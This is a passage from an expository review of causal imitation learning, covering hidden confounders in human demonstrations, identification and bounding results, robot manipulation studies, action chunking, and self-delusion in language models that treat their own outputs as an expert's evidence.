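The researchers tested CausIL on hourly records of real intensive-care patients. The data didn't include the clinicians' treatments, so the researchers generated treatments with a fixed formula based on vital signs and the previous level of lactate, a blood marker of severity. They also simulated noisy measurements of lactate. When they reversed the relation between lactate and its measurement, the clone that used the measurement performed much worse, while CausIL's performance stayed stable.

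CausIL also had lower errors than cloning on patients with very high lactate who had been in intensive care for at least 12 hours. The theory doesn't explain this result, because it guarantees stability only if severe illness stays about as common as before. No clinician made any of the decisions, so the test can't show whether real clinicians satisfy the conditions.

### Do people satisfy the assumptions?

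Shao and colleagues point out that additive noise is plausible for drones, since gusts and vibrations add to their movement, and for costs, which add up in money. They exclude much of health care because confounding there is typically nonlinear.

Human states such as tiredness often change how strongly a person responds. The drone numbers can also describe a car and its driver. When u = 1, the driver is tired and makes no correction, and when u = −1, the driver is alert and corrects by twice the distance. The average response is still −s. But the estimate from the instrument is a = 1 − s, a policy that holds the car 1 meter to the right of the center, where the driver was not aiming in either state.

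Additive noise is an even worse fit for choices between separate options. Suppose a person presses one of two buttons, labeled 0 and 1, and slips one time in ten. The recorded action averages 0.9 when they mean 1 and 0.1 when they mean 0, so the average error depends on what they intended. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that without assumptions about the errors, it can be impossible to identify the expert's policy from a noisy version, even if that policy is deterministic. For example, someone who goes left 60% of the time may intend to go left and err 40% of the time, or intend to go right and err 60% of the time. The paper therefore assumes limits on both how frequent errors are and how much they concentrate on one wrong action.

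An earlier state is also a doubtful instrument if the person reacts to it directly, and the human demonstrations that Lazzati and colleagues studied suggest that people do. Suppose the drone pilot responds equally to the present position s and the earlier position z, so that a = −0.5s − 0.5z + u. The instrument still gives a slope of −1 for the present position, because the estimate includes the response to the earlier one. The engineer could let the policy use z as well, but would then need an even earlier state as another instrument.

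The noise also has to fade within a known time. A glance at a phone lasts seconds, but a driver's fatigue can last the whole recording and affect every recorded state. Shao and colleagues note that noise correlated across all time steps is indistinguishable from the expert's intentions. A drone that pulls to the left for the whole flight produces the same log as a pilot who wants to fly left of the line. If such an influence can be recovered at all, it has to be inferred as a fixed hidden context.

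Finally, these methods remove the disturbance on the assumption that the person didn't respond to it, but a skilled pilot may hear the wind or feel it through the controls. Suppose the log stores the pilot's control input instead of the drone's movement, and the pilot counters each gust with an input of −s − u. This cancels the gust and returns the drone exactly to the line. Cloning from s gives a slope of −1.5, and the instrument gives −1. In a wind that pushes 1 meter to the right at every step, the pilot stays on the line, the clone settles about 0.67 meters away, and the corrected policy settles 1 meter away. The clone does better here because a position to the right of the line is evidence of wind from the left, to which the pilot was responding, and the instrument removes that evidence along with the noise.

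## Can the hidden state be inferred from the demonstrations themselves, and what can be guaranteed if it cannot?

An influence that lasts for a whole recording, such as an icy road, leaves no earlier state to use as an instrument, but every step provides evidence of it. Vuorio and colleagues prove that this evidence can be enough to learn the interventional policy from demonstrations alone.

### Treating each recording as a separate world

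Their theorem covers a hidden variable c that stays constant within each run. It assumes that the demonstrator's action depends only on the current state and c, and that the next state depends only on those two and the action. It also requires infinitely many runs, each infinitely long, in which every combination of state and action keeps recurring.

In each run i, the engineer counts how often each action followed each state, and how often each next state followed each state and action. Because c never changes within a run and every combination recurs, these counts give the exact probabilities π̂ᵢ(a | s) and p̂ᵢ(s′ | s, a) for that run's value of c. The engineer never finds out what the value is, but doesn't need to. When the imitator acts, it compares its own experience with each recorded run and gives the run a weight:

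wᵢ ∝ ∏ₜ p̂ᵢ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The imitator then takes action a with probability Σᵢ wᵢ · π̂ᵢ(a | s), with the weights scaled to sum to 1. The weights depend only on what followed the imitator's actions, not on how likely the demonstrator was to take them. Each value of c also appears among the recorded runs as often as it occurs in the world, so averaging over runs is the same as averaging over c. The result is therefore the interventional policy.

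In the five-armed bandit, after one unrewarded pull of arm 3, each recorded run in which arm 3 was best gets a third of the weight of any other run. The imitator then pulls arm 3 again 14% of the time. Counterfactual teaching gives the same rate but needs a demonstrator to answer at every step.

Recurrence is the first assumption that human recordings violate, partly because the recordings end and partly because people who know the hidden state avoid some actions, so their recordings don't show what those actions lead to. For example, a driver who has heard about ice on the road never takes a bend at full speed. If the imitator does and skids, the recordings from icy roads contain nothing to compare the skid with.

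Better demonstrators have to be recorded for longer because they make fewer wrong choices. The bandit's demonstrator pulls a wrong arm 40% of the time, so each wrong arm comes up about ten times in 100 pulls. A demonstrator who was right 99% of the time would need about 4,000 pulls to try each wrong arm ten times, and one who was always right would never try them.

The other assumptions are also doubtful for people. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden factor may affect only a short section of a road. People also react to earlier events, although an engineer can partly account for this by including recent events in the state.

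### Learning from the imitator's own exploration

Vuorio and colleagues' practical method lets the imitator try out the actions that the demonstrator avoided. It has four steps:

1. The imitator acts in the environment without knowing c, and an inference model learns to guess c from the run so far. Nobody tells the model the right answer. It trains together with a second model that predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the guess, so a guess counts as good if it improves these predictions.
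2. The inference model reads the stored demonstrations and adds a guess about c to each one.
3. The policy learns by ordinary cloning to predict the demonstrator's action from the current state and the guess.
4. When the imitator is in use, it updates its guess after every step and acts on it.

This avoids self-delusion because the actions in the first step carried no information about c, so the inference model never learned to treat actions as evidence. Stored demonstrations are enough here, unlike in counterfactual teaching, because the exploration shows how c affects the environment.

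In the bandit, the trained imitator closely matched the exact interventional policy, both on the demonstrator's runs and on its own runs. It needed the exploration data and more training than plain cloning. Generative adversarial imitation learning failed in the bandit. A policy that always makes the same choice can maximize the reward this method learns, even though the demonstrator's choices vary.

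Vuorio and colleagues also tested the method on the simulated spacecraft with unknown engine controls and on the two running tasks. It clearly outperformed cloning with memory in all three, matched DAgger in two and came close in the third. DAgger has an advantage in one of the running tasks, where a four-legged robot gets only noisy hints about where its goal is and may set off in the wrong direction. With DAgger, the robot also learns how to recover, because the demonstrator's answers show it what to do.

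These tests used trained programs as demonstrators and an unlimited supply of demonstrations. Vuorio and colleagues didn't try to reduce the amount of data the method needs, and they note that it does not address compounding error. To learn the signs of ice, a car would also have to drive on ice without being given the road condition, or practice in a simulator that models ice correctly.

They also describe a version that needs no exploration. It learns a simulator from the demonstrations and trains the inference model on simulated runs. They expect this to be harder in practice, and the simulator's predictions about the effects of actions that no demonstrator took are only guesses.

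The method also assumes that c can be inferred from the environment. For the person who goes left twice or right twice, the hidden intention affects only the turns, so the inference model would be unable to infer it. The imitator would then choose at random at each junction, even though a clone with the full history reproduces the person's walks exactly.

### What economists can recover from short records of choices

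The theorem requires infinitely long runs because it treats each run separately. Economists have worked out how short the runs can be if we pool many of them. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, consider people who belong to a few hidden types and ask when the data determine each type's share of the population and its policy, without assuming a particular formula for the policy.

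Suppose a log shows whether drivers slowed down at a certain bend, with several trips for each driver. There are two types of driver, and a driver's choices on different trips are independent once we know the type. These two populations look the same until the third trip:

| Population | Slow on one trip | Slow on both of two trips | Slow on all three trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half slow down 60% of the time, half never do | 30% | 18% | 10.8% |
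| A fifth slow down 90% of the time, the rest 15% | 30% | 18% | 14.85% |

With three trips, we can solve for the rate x at which each type slows down. Whatever the two rates are, there are numbers s and r such that both satisfy x² = sx − r. Averaging this equation over all drivers in the first population gives 0.18 = 0.30s − r. Multiplying it by x before averaging gives 0.108 = 0.18s − 0.30r. The solution is s = 0.6 and r = 0, so x² = 0.6x and the two rates are 0.6 and 0. The overall rate of 30% then means half the drivers belong to each type. With only two trips, we would have just the first equation, which many values of s and r satisfy.

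Kasahara and Shimotsu's 2006 working paper explains the same threshold by counting facts and unknowns when each type's rate may change from trip to trip. Two trips give three facts about five unknowns, and three trips give seven facts about seven. If the rates stay constant and the log contains nothing else, M types require 2M − 1 trips.

Recorded circumstances such as rain or darkness reduce this requirement. Three periods are enough if the circumstances take at least as many values as there are types and the types respond to them differently enough.

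These counts assume that the type affects only the person's choices. If it also affects how the environment responds, as ice does, six periods are enough under similar conditions. The engineer selects runs that match one another in state and action at steps 1, 3 and 5. With those steps fixed, steps 2, 4 and 6 are independent for a given type, so they can be used like the three trips. The engineer then knows how common each type is, how each type acts and how the environment responds, which is all the interventional policy requires.

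Pooling therefore replaces endless runs with runs of six steps, although determining the answer exactly still takes an unlimited number of them. Pooling doesn't remove the problem with skilled demonstrators. If drivers who know about ice never speed on it, no number of recordings will show what would happen if they did.

A hidden state that changes during the run needs surprisingly few periods. Hu and Shum (2012), in *Nonparametric identification of dynamic models with unobserved state variables*, prove that five consecutive periods are enough, or four if the same probabilities apply in every period. One of Hu and Shum's examples is a shopper whose beliefs about each brand change with experience, while the record shows only purchases and the number of advertisements seen. The main conditions are:

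- The record and the hidden state depend only on the previous period, and the previous hidden state affects the present record only through the present hidden state and the previous record.
- Earlier and later observations contain enough information to tell the hidden states apart.
- The hidden state changes how the present record depends on the previous one.
- Some known feature of the next observation, such as its median, rises with the hidden state, so that the engineer can put the hidden states in order.

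In a 2008 working paper, Hu and Shum check these conditions in a well-known model of a real person's decisions. Harold Zurcher managed a bus depot and decided each week whether to replace a bus's engine, based on its mileage since the last replacement. Hu and Shum add a hidden state, such as road conditions, to the model. The model plausibly meets the conditions if the hidden state affects how far the buses travel. It fails them if the hidden state affects only the cost of keeping an old engine, because the mileage after a replacement then contains no information about the hidden state.

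The second version is a smaller problem for imitation than for economics, because in that case a clone given the full history already reproduces the recorded behavior.

The conditions still exclude many cases. The hidden state has to be a single number, so the theorem doesn't cover a driver who is both tired and listening to the traffic news. If the hidden state varies continuously, like tiredness, the record must also contain a continuous variable, so a log that shows only whether the driver braked isn't enough.

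### When the hidden fact is new at every step

A driver may glimpse a child between parked cars, react, and never see the child again. Earlier observations contain no information about the child, and the event is too brief to leave a pattern. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study such cases in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is a task in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state, the action and fresh random events. In their version, the demonstrator sees some of these random events before acting, and the imitator doesn't.

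They prove that no policy is then guaranteed to match the demonstrator. For any record in which every combination of state, action and reward can occur, they construct a model that fits the record but in which every policy based on the current state earns less than the demonstrator.

The proof and their more positive results both rely on bounds. Bareinboim (2024) gives two conditions for using old recordings to calculate how well a new policy would do. No hidden variable may influence both the recorded actions and what follows them, and the recordings must include every action the new policy would take. When either condition fails, researchers often use partial identification, which means calculating a range instead of a single value.

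Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. In a certain situation, drivers keep their speed 80% of the time and earn 0.9 on average, and they slow down 20% of the time and earn 0.7. Their overall average is 0.72 + 0.14 = 0.86. A car that always keeps its speed earns 0.9 on average in the 80% of cases where the drivers did the same. In the other 20%, the record doesn't show what keeping speed would have earned, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. The car's average is therefore between 0.72 and 0.92. In general, if R is the average recorded reward for an action and P is how often the demonstrator took it, the reward for always taking it is between

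R · P and R · P + (1 − P)

For always slowing down, the range is 0.14 to 0.94. In the worst model, any action the drivers didn't take would have earned nothing. The drivers then earn the sum of the two lower limits, 0.86, while an imitator earns a weighted average of them, at most 0.72. This completes the proof for a single step. With more steps, similar ranges apply to the next state, and in the worst model, cases missing from the record lead to the worst state.

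In this example, a car that always keeps its speed is safer than the clone. It is guaranteed 0.72, while a clone that slows down 20% of the time is guaranteed only 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.14, or about 0.60.

The width of each range is 1 − P, so the bounds are narrow for actions that demonstrators usually take and wide for those they rarely take. The bounds also widen with each step. If the imitator always takes an action that demonstrators take 95% of the time, the width grows from 0.05 after one step to about 0.5 after 14.

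Ruan and colleagues report that imitators fell short of the demonstrator in all of 1,000 random models. The comparison was probably with the worst model that fits each record, since some random demonstrators would be bad enough for an imitator to beat. The result therefore probably doesn't mean that imitation usually fails.

### What a robust imitator guarantees

Guarantees become possible if the hidden fact affects either the reward or the next state, but not both. Suppose it affects only the reward. The engineer can then learn from the record how actions change the state, and can calculate the worst-case gap between the demonstrator and a policy π:

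Σ R(s, a) · P(a | s) · [ρ(s) − π(a | s) · ρ_π(s)]

The sum runs over all states and actions. ρ(s) is how much time the demonstrator spends in state s, with later steps counting less, and ρ_π(s) is the same for the imitator. The engineer looks for the policy that minimizes this gap under the least favorable reward function considered plausible. If the gap is zero or less, the policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the demonstrator; otherwise there is no guarantee. In the driving example, the smallest gap is 0.86 − 0.72 = 0.14.

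An imitator can close the gap by spending more time in good states than the demonstrator did. One of the paper's test models has two states and two actions, and practically all the reward comes from one action in one state. We can calculate from the paper's listed probabilities that the demonstrator spends 53% of the time in that state and earns about 0.26 per step in the long run. An imitator that always takes the rewarding action there, and in the other state takes the action more likely to lead back, spends 57% of its time in the rewarding state. It earns at least 0.28 per step, even if the rewarding action earns nothing whenever the demonstrator would have chosen the other one. The guarantee is therefore easiest to get when few actions earn reward and the demonstrator spends more time than necessary in poor states.

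Ruan and colleagues' algorithm for this case adapts generative adversarial imitation learning. It multiplies the imitator's training signal for each action by how often the demonstrator took that action in the same state, so rare actions count for less. When the hidden fact affects the next state instead, a second algorithm trains the imitator in the least favorable environment that is consistent with the recorded demonstrations.

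The first algorithm consistently outperformed cloning and ordinary adversarial imitation in a driving simulation where the demonstrator knew about slippery roads. Ruan and colleagues tested the second on a treatment decision, using intensive-care records that omit factors such as the caregivers' experience. It again did best, while cloning and adversarial imitation performed worse than the doctors. This test was also a simulation, so it doesn't show how real patients would have fared.

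Another kind of guarantee depends on how much the history reveals about what the demonstrator saw. If no noise is hidden from the demonstrator, Shao and colleagues' bound on the imitation gap over T steps becomes T²(2ε/√d + 2δ) for a clone that uses the history, where ε is the clone's error and d is the number of dimensions of the action. The bound still includes δ, which represents what the history doesn't reveal. An engineer can't measure δ, because the record doesn't contain what the demonstrator saw.

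Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti calculate tight bounds on how an observed run could have gone if the agent had acted differently, across all causal models that fit what is known about the task. Their work addresses the same problem of many models fitting the same data, though it isn't about demonstrations.

Bounds can also shorten experiments. Bareinboim and colleagues describe agents that first learn what they can from confounded recordings and then improve by trial and error. In the driving example, if the recordings implied that slowing down earns at most 0.6, the car would never need to try it, because keeping its speed earns at least 0.72.

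## What do data from real people show, and how much does recording more help?

Most of the tests so far used programs as demonstrators. The highway recordings came from real drivers, but researchers altered them to fit a causal model. Real people pause, differ from one another and know things that no engineer put into a simulation. Recordings of people can show whether this makes them harder to imitate, but seldom show which hidden state is responsible, because nobody recorded it.

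### Cloning programs and cloning people

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared human and machine-generated demonstrations for simulated robot arms. The machine-generated ones came from a program that they had saved at several stages of its training. One experienced operator, controlling the arm remotely, gave 200 demonstrations of each task. Six operators of varying skill also gave 50 demonstrations each. The researchers then trained clones with and without memory:

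| Task | Demonstrator | Success without memory | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can | Program | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| Move a can | One person | 95.3% | 100% |
| Move a can | Six people | 86.0% | 100% |
| Put a square nut on a rod | One person | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| Put a square nut on a rod | Six people | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | One person | 17.3% | 71.3% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | Six people | 11.3% | 65.3% |

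With the nut, memory raised the clone's success rate by 25 percentage points when six people gave the demonstrations, but by only 5 when one person did. We would expect this if each operator's habits act as a hidden variable, because the clone can then use the start of a run to help predict the rest. The comparison with the program is weaker evidence, because the program could solve only the two easiest tasks. With the can, memory helped about as much for the program as for the single operator, whose clone was already close to 100% without it.

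Another result from the same study shows more clearly that findings from program demonstrators may not hold for people. Mandlekar and colleagues also tried a method that learns from recorded rewards as well as actions. On the can task, it beat memoryless cloning by 75.3% to 64.7% when the demonstrator was a program, but lost by 62.7% to 86.0% when the demonstrators were the six people.

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, reused the recordings of the two most experienced and the two least experienced of the six operators. On the nut task, clones of the inexperienced pair needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations as clones of the experienced pair to reach the same success rate with a limit of 25 seconds, but only 1.11 times as many with a limit of 100 seconds. Most of the difference was therefore in pace, which the clones had copied. On the can task,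 the longer limit reduced the ratio much less, from 1.88 to 1.61.

Mixing the two pairs' demonstrations itself made them less useful. If each demonstration were as useful as in an unmixed dataset, a half-and-half dataset for the nut task would need 1.22 times as many demonstrations as one from the experienced pair. It actually needed about 1.38 times as many, which is 13% more than expected. With 100 demonstrations and the longer limit, clones of the mixture succeeded 47% of the time, less often than clones of either the inexperienced pair alone (52%) or the experienced pair alone (57%).

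These clones had memory, so memory alone doesn't solve the problem of differing operators. Guo and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the inexperienced pair's longer demonstrations dominated the training, but they didn't test whether the clones mixed up the operators' strategies. An engineer could check this by giving the clone the operator's identity as an input, just as a driving clone can be given a turn command.

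### Pauses, and predicting several actions at once

Lazzati and colleagues found a simple case of hidden timing in recordings of people using a robot arm to open a drawer. When the gripper reached the handle, the operators held still for several steps before pulling, perhaps to make sure of the grip. The images hardly change during the pause, so a memoryless clone can't infer how long the pause has lasted. On a held-out demonstration, its predictions were clearly worse than those of a clone that used older images, but only around this pause.

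Such a clone can only pull with the same probability at every step, like the memoryless policy in Laroche and colleagues' example of "continue" and "stop". It sometimes pulls before it has a firm grip and sometimes waits far too long. A clone that always takes the most likely action never pulls, because the operators spend most of these steps waiting. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that real clones often stop moving at difficult points where the expert data contain pauses and small movements. The paper's remedy detects when the robot's joints have barely moved for a set time and then nudges the robot.

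Action chunking, the prediction of several actions at once, can also avoid the problem. From an image of the gripper just before it reaches the handle, the clone can output the approach, the whole pause and the start of the pull. A delayed policy, which chooses each action from an older image, can also reproduce the pause. At the end of a nine-step pause, the image from ten steps earlier shows the gripper arriving, so the clone can learn from it when to pull.

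Chunking also makes a clone stick to a choice for longer. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and for the first 40 steps the images don't show which side it has chosen. A clone that predicts one action at a time chooses a side 40 times, while one that predicts 20 actions at once chooses twice, although those two choices still disagree half the time.

Lazzati and colleagues found a way to test how much this persistence matters. They took a clone trained to predict chunks and, at every step, picked at random how old an image to use. A clone run in this way never commits to a sequence of actions, yet it succeeded nearly as often as ordinary chunking, or more often:

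| Tasks | Single actions | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 household tasks | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Square nut | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Passing a hammer | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Hanging a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Long-held intentions explain little of chunking's success in these tasks. A fixed delay can't reproduce all of that success, and Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an averaging effect, because a chunking clone works like many predictors, each using an image of a different age.

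Pauses don't fully explain why chunking helps either. Across the 90 household tasks, there was little correlation between how much older images helped predict the person's actions and how much chunking improved success. Chunking also reduces compounding error, because older images were taken when the robot had drifted less. Under certain smoothness conditions, Lazzati and colleagues construct a case in which the loss of a single-action clone grows in proportion to 2^H over H steps. For a clone that uses chunks or delays of k steps and predicts accurately throughout, they prove a bound that grows as (k + 1)^(H/k). With H = 20 and k = 10, these factors are about a million and 121.

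*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes a related argument, which assumes that the system is stable, so that small disturbances die out by themselves. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested this assumption by adding small errors to a robot's actions in twelve manipulation tasks. Clearly stable states were rare, and errors often grew whether the robot finished its chunk or planned again, so stability can't fully explain why chunking helps.

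Chunking slows reactions. At 20 actions per second, a robot that carries out ten actions before using a new image goes half a second without visual feedback, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 meters. A fixed delay of ten steps makes every reaction half a second late. Lazzati and colleagues list several attempts to ease this trade-off, including chunks of mixed lengths, a learned chunk length and a predictive model that decides when to switch to a new chunk. They also trained an explicit set of delayed clones that outperformed chunking in many tasks. Still, as of August 2026, they knew of almost no large robot policy developed since chunking became popular that didn't use it.

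Chunking adds no information about the world. If a car has no information about the ice and starts a chunk by driving as if the road is dry, it will keep driving that way at least until the chunk ends.

### Recording where people look and what they mark

Eye tracking can show which part of a scene the demonstrator was using. In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran (2020) trained networks to respond more strongly to the parts of an image where the person had looked, and reported that this reduced causal confusion. The networks need gaze data only during training.

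Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, tested a similar method with people who played 15 Atari games. For each frame, they made a map of where the player looked at that moment and shortly before and after. They then penalized the network when its own pattern of activity differed from the map. On average, this raised scores by 13% over plain cloning. When the previous action was visible on the screen as a misleading cue, the gain was 27%. In a driving simulator it was about 8%. (The much larger percentages in the paper's abstract compare these gains with those of the next-best method.)

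Gaze therefore helps most when the record contains both the cause and a misleading correlate. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address the habit of copying the previous action. Gaze also can't reveal what a driver heard on the radio. A player's gaze can even land on a detail missing from the recording, because the players saw the games at full resolution while the network received small gray images.

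In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) ask demonstrators to point out what matters for the task. In their example, a person teaches a robot to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. If it is always 20 cm to the right, "reach for the cup" and "reach 20 cm to the right of the bowl" predict the same movements in every demonstration. More demonstrations of this kind don't help, and the robot may fail if someone moves the bowl.

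The method works as follows:

1. The person sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects, and a camera records the markers' positions.
2. During the demonstration, the person says things like "pick up the cup". Software finds the objects that the person named or marked and blacks out the rest of each image.
3. The robot learns to act from these images, and part of its network also learns to reproduce the marker positions.
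4. Another network learns to extract the same information from complete images, so the robot needs neither markers nor speech when it works alone.

In a user study, ten people taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about 9 demonstrations in five minutes with markers and speech, and about 11 in five minutes without. Dai and colleagues pooled the demonstrations and trained both CIVIL and plain cloning on about seven minutes' worth. Across nine arrangements of the objects and three training runs, the robot succeeded more than 77% of the time with CIVIL and about 40% with plain cloning.

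This is a large gain for little extra effort, but the study had only ten participants, eight of whom had interacted with robots before. The markers also gave the robot exact positions to learn from, so some of the gain may come from better measurements rather than from knowing the person's reasons.

CIVIL assumes that people act only on features that the robot could find in its own images. It therefore addresses causal confusion but not state that the images don't show. If a driver said "I'm slowing down because the forecast mentioned ice", CIVIL would search the image for the objects named in the sentence and would not use the forecast.

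### Can people report their own reasons?

Methods like CIVIL depend on people knowing what influenced them. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have limited access to the causes of their judgments and explain them using general theories of how such judgments work. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), this view implies that people's explanations are right when their theory happens to be right and wrong when the real influence isn't obvious. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a later experiment in which people chose between faces and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for another. Many people didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had not chosen.

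More recent evidence is more favorable. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between two homes or two movies, each described by nine attributes, and then to report how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fit the actual choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. A group of decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

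The participants also did better than observers who saw all their choices and were paid for accurate descriptions, so they weren't just inferring from their own behavior. The participants were less good at describing how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% identified the whole method correctly, compared with 17% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied widely between people, and none of the traits Morris and colleagues measured predicted it.

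This suggests that people can often say which items on a list mattered to them. But the participants knew to pay attention to how they chose, and they had all nine attributes in front of them. Drivers have no such list, and if an engineer gave them one, their answers would leave out any influence that nobody had thought to list.

Reports about facts are probably more reliable than reports about reasons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes a similar distinction between the information involved in a person's thinking, which they may be able to report, and the process that used it. To deal with the icy road, an engineer only needs to record whether each driver had heard the forecast, not how they weighed it. It is better to record this before the trip, since a driver who has just skidded may claim to have expected ice.

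If the car can also receive the forecast, cloning can use it as an ordinary input. If the car can't, the notes are still useful. In the five-armed bandit, if someone had written down which arm was best in each recorded run, the engineer could calculate how often an arm gives a reward when it is the best one and when it isn't. The imitator could use these rates to work out which arm is best from its rewards alone, without treating its own pulls as evidence. This removes the need for very long recordings, but the recordings still lack actions that informed people never take.

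### Showing the demonstrator less

The other remedy at the source is to have demonstrators act only on information the imitator will also have. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *HABIT*, recorded more than 10,000 demonstrations in which one person worked beside a robot that another person controlled. Both knew the order of the steps in advance, so the robot's operator could reach for an object before the partner had pointed to it, and nothing in the images would explain the movement. Song and colleagues therefore told operators to act only after seeing their partner act, and banned any signals that the recording would miss. They also varied how long the partner waited before pointing.

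They didn't test these rules separately, so we don't know how much the rules helped. The match was also incomplete. The robot's own cameras often don't show exactly what a gesture refers to, so Song and colleagues put an extra camera on the partner's head, but they trained the robots without it.

Instructions can also remove pauses. *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (2026) required operators to keep moving unless something else in the scene was in motion, and most demonstrations had to take no more than 20 seconds. These rules make people easier to predict, but if an operator would have paused to check the grip, the clone won't learn to check it.

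The effect of matching the demonstrator's information to the imitator's is easier to measure when the demonstrator is a program. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) used a driving simulator in which the demonstrator has the exact position and speed of all other road users, even those hidden from view, while the imitator has only its sensors. When the program brakes for a hidden pedestrian, the imitator's sensor data show no reason for it. Nguyen and colleagues made the program ignore road users and traffic lights outside the imitator's camera view. They also made it slow down at night and in heavy rain and leave more room when turning, because the imitator can't measure other cars' movements as precisely.

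With the same network and the same amount of data, the imitator's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on long routes, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on short routes. The program scored 73 on the long routes both before and after the changes, so its demonstrations became easier to imitate without getting better by this measure. But some of the changes made the program more cautious as well as less informed, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the two.

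Nguyen and colleagues also gave the imitator more information about the program's intention. Supplying three points along the route instead of one raised the long-route score from 40.7 to 42.1. They had already achieved a larger gain, from 34.1 to 40.7, by removing a part of the network that gave the single route point too much influence. An imitator can thus have the demonstrator's intention as an input and still use it badly. The researchers leave open whether their findings carry over to human demonstrations.

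Zisselman and colleagues worked with human demonstrators and hid more from them than from the imitator. After training on two peg shapes, clones of people who could see everything inserted two new shapes in 20% and 17% of attempts. Clones of people who couldn't see the shape of the hole succeeded in 100% and 96%. Part of the researchers' error bound for new tasks grows with √(I/m), where I is the amount of information about the task that the demonstrator uses and m is the number of different tasks demonstrated. Halving the information therefore reduces this part of the bound as much as doubling the number of tasks, provided that the demonstrators can still do the task. When the researchers covered the images with heavy noise instead, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, and their clones inserted the new shapes in 21% and 54% of attempts.

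Limiting what the demonstrator perceives works best for information that a screen can hide. It can't make people forget a route they know or a warning they heard that morning. It can also be dangerous on a real road, because a driver who wears earplugs to match a car without a microphone may miss a horn. Adding a microphone to the car would be safer.

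## What happens when language models imitate text whose authors knew more than they wrote?

Engineers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across a huge collection of writing. This stage, called pretraining, is behavioral cloning with the text so far as the history. The record contains only the finished text and leaves out things that shaped it, such as a biographer's notes, a mathematician's failed attempts or a reporter's phone calls.

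A model that writes a whole document alone can match the record despite these omissions. What an author knew affects only the words, just as the intention of the person who goes left twice or right twice affects only the turns. An ideal model would therefore produce each kind of document as often as people do, and a biography it invented would be as consistent as a real one. The biography could still be false, because the model may lack the relevant facts. Once a reader replies to the model, its text may also stop matching the record.

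### One word from the model

In the four-word conversation of Ortega and colleagues, a person and a model take turns, and the person starts. Let θ stand for whatever the person knows or intends. The model's prediction of the fourth word is an average over θ:

P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) = Σ_θ P(x₄ | θ, x₁, x₂, x₃) · P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃)

If the person had written all three words, the probability of each θ would be

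P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁) is the probability that someone with this knowledge would have written the second word. The model wrote that word without the knowledge, so the factor has to drop out:

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The second word still appears in the last factor, because the person read it before writing the third.

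Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer says the menu is tacos. A similar case, with invented numbers, is a restaurant that serves either burgers or tacos with equal probability. In the recorded conversations, the staff name the right food 95% of the time. The customer can see other people's trays and replies "Are you sure?" after 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones.

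Now the model guesses "burgers" and the customer replies "Are you sure?" If the model treats its own answer as a staff member's, burgers get a weight of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and tacos get 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, so the probability of burgers is 76%. If it leaves out the factors for its own answer (0.95 and 0.05), the weights are 0.1 and 0.6, and the probability of burgers is 14%.

An ordinary language model processes every token in the same way, whoever wrote it. Ortega and colleagues recommend using different symbols for a word the model observes and the same word when the model generates it, which counts as an intervention. With two possible words at each of three positions, there are then 64 possible histories instead of 8. Chat systems do mark whose turn it is, but this doesn't remove the error if well-informed people wrote the example answers, because the text marked as the model's then comes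 from people who knew more than they wrote. Ortega and colleagues also warn that if generated text ends up in a later training set, relearning from it only confirms the model's delusions.

### A padlock whose code the experts know

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this could happen. A model that is unsure who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". Once that guess is in the text, the model continues as if the name had been written by someone who knew who the author was.

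One experiment tested the idea with a simulated padlock that has 15 two-way switches. The player flips one switch per turn until the switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are always the same, and the last five are random. The demonstrators are programs that have access to the whole code, so they never need more than 15 flips. A small language model learned from sequences that listed the starting positions, the flips and a final token for success.

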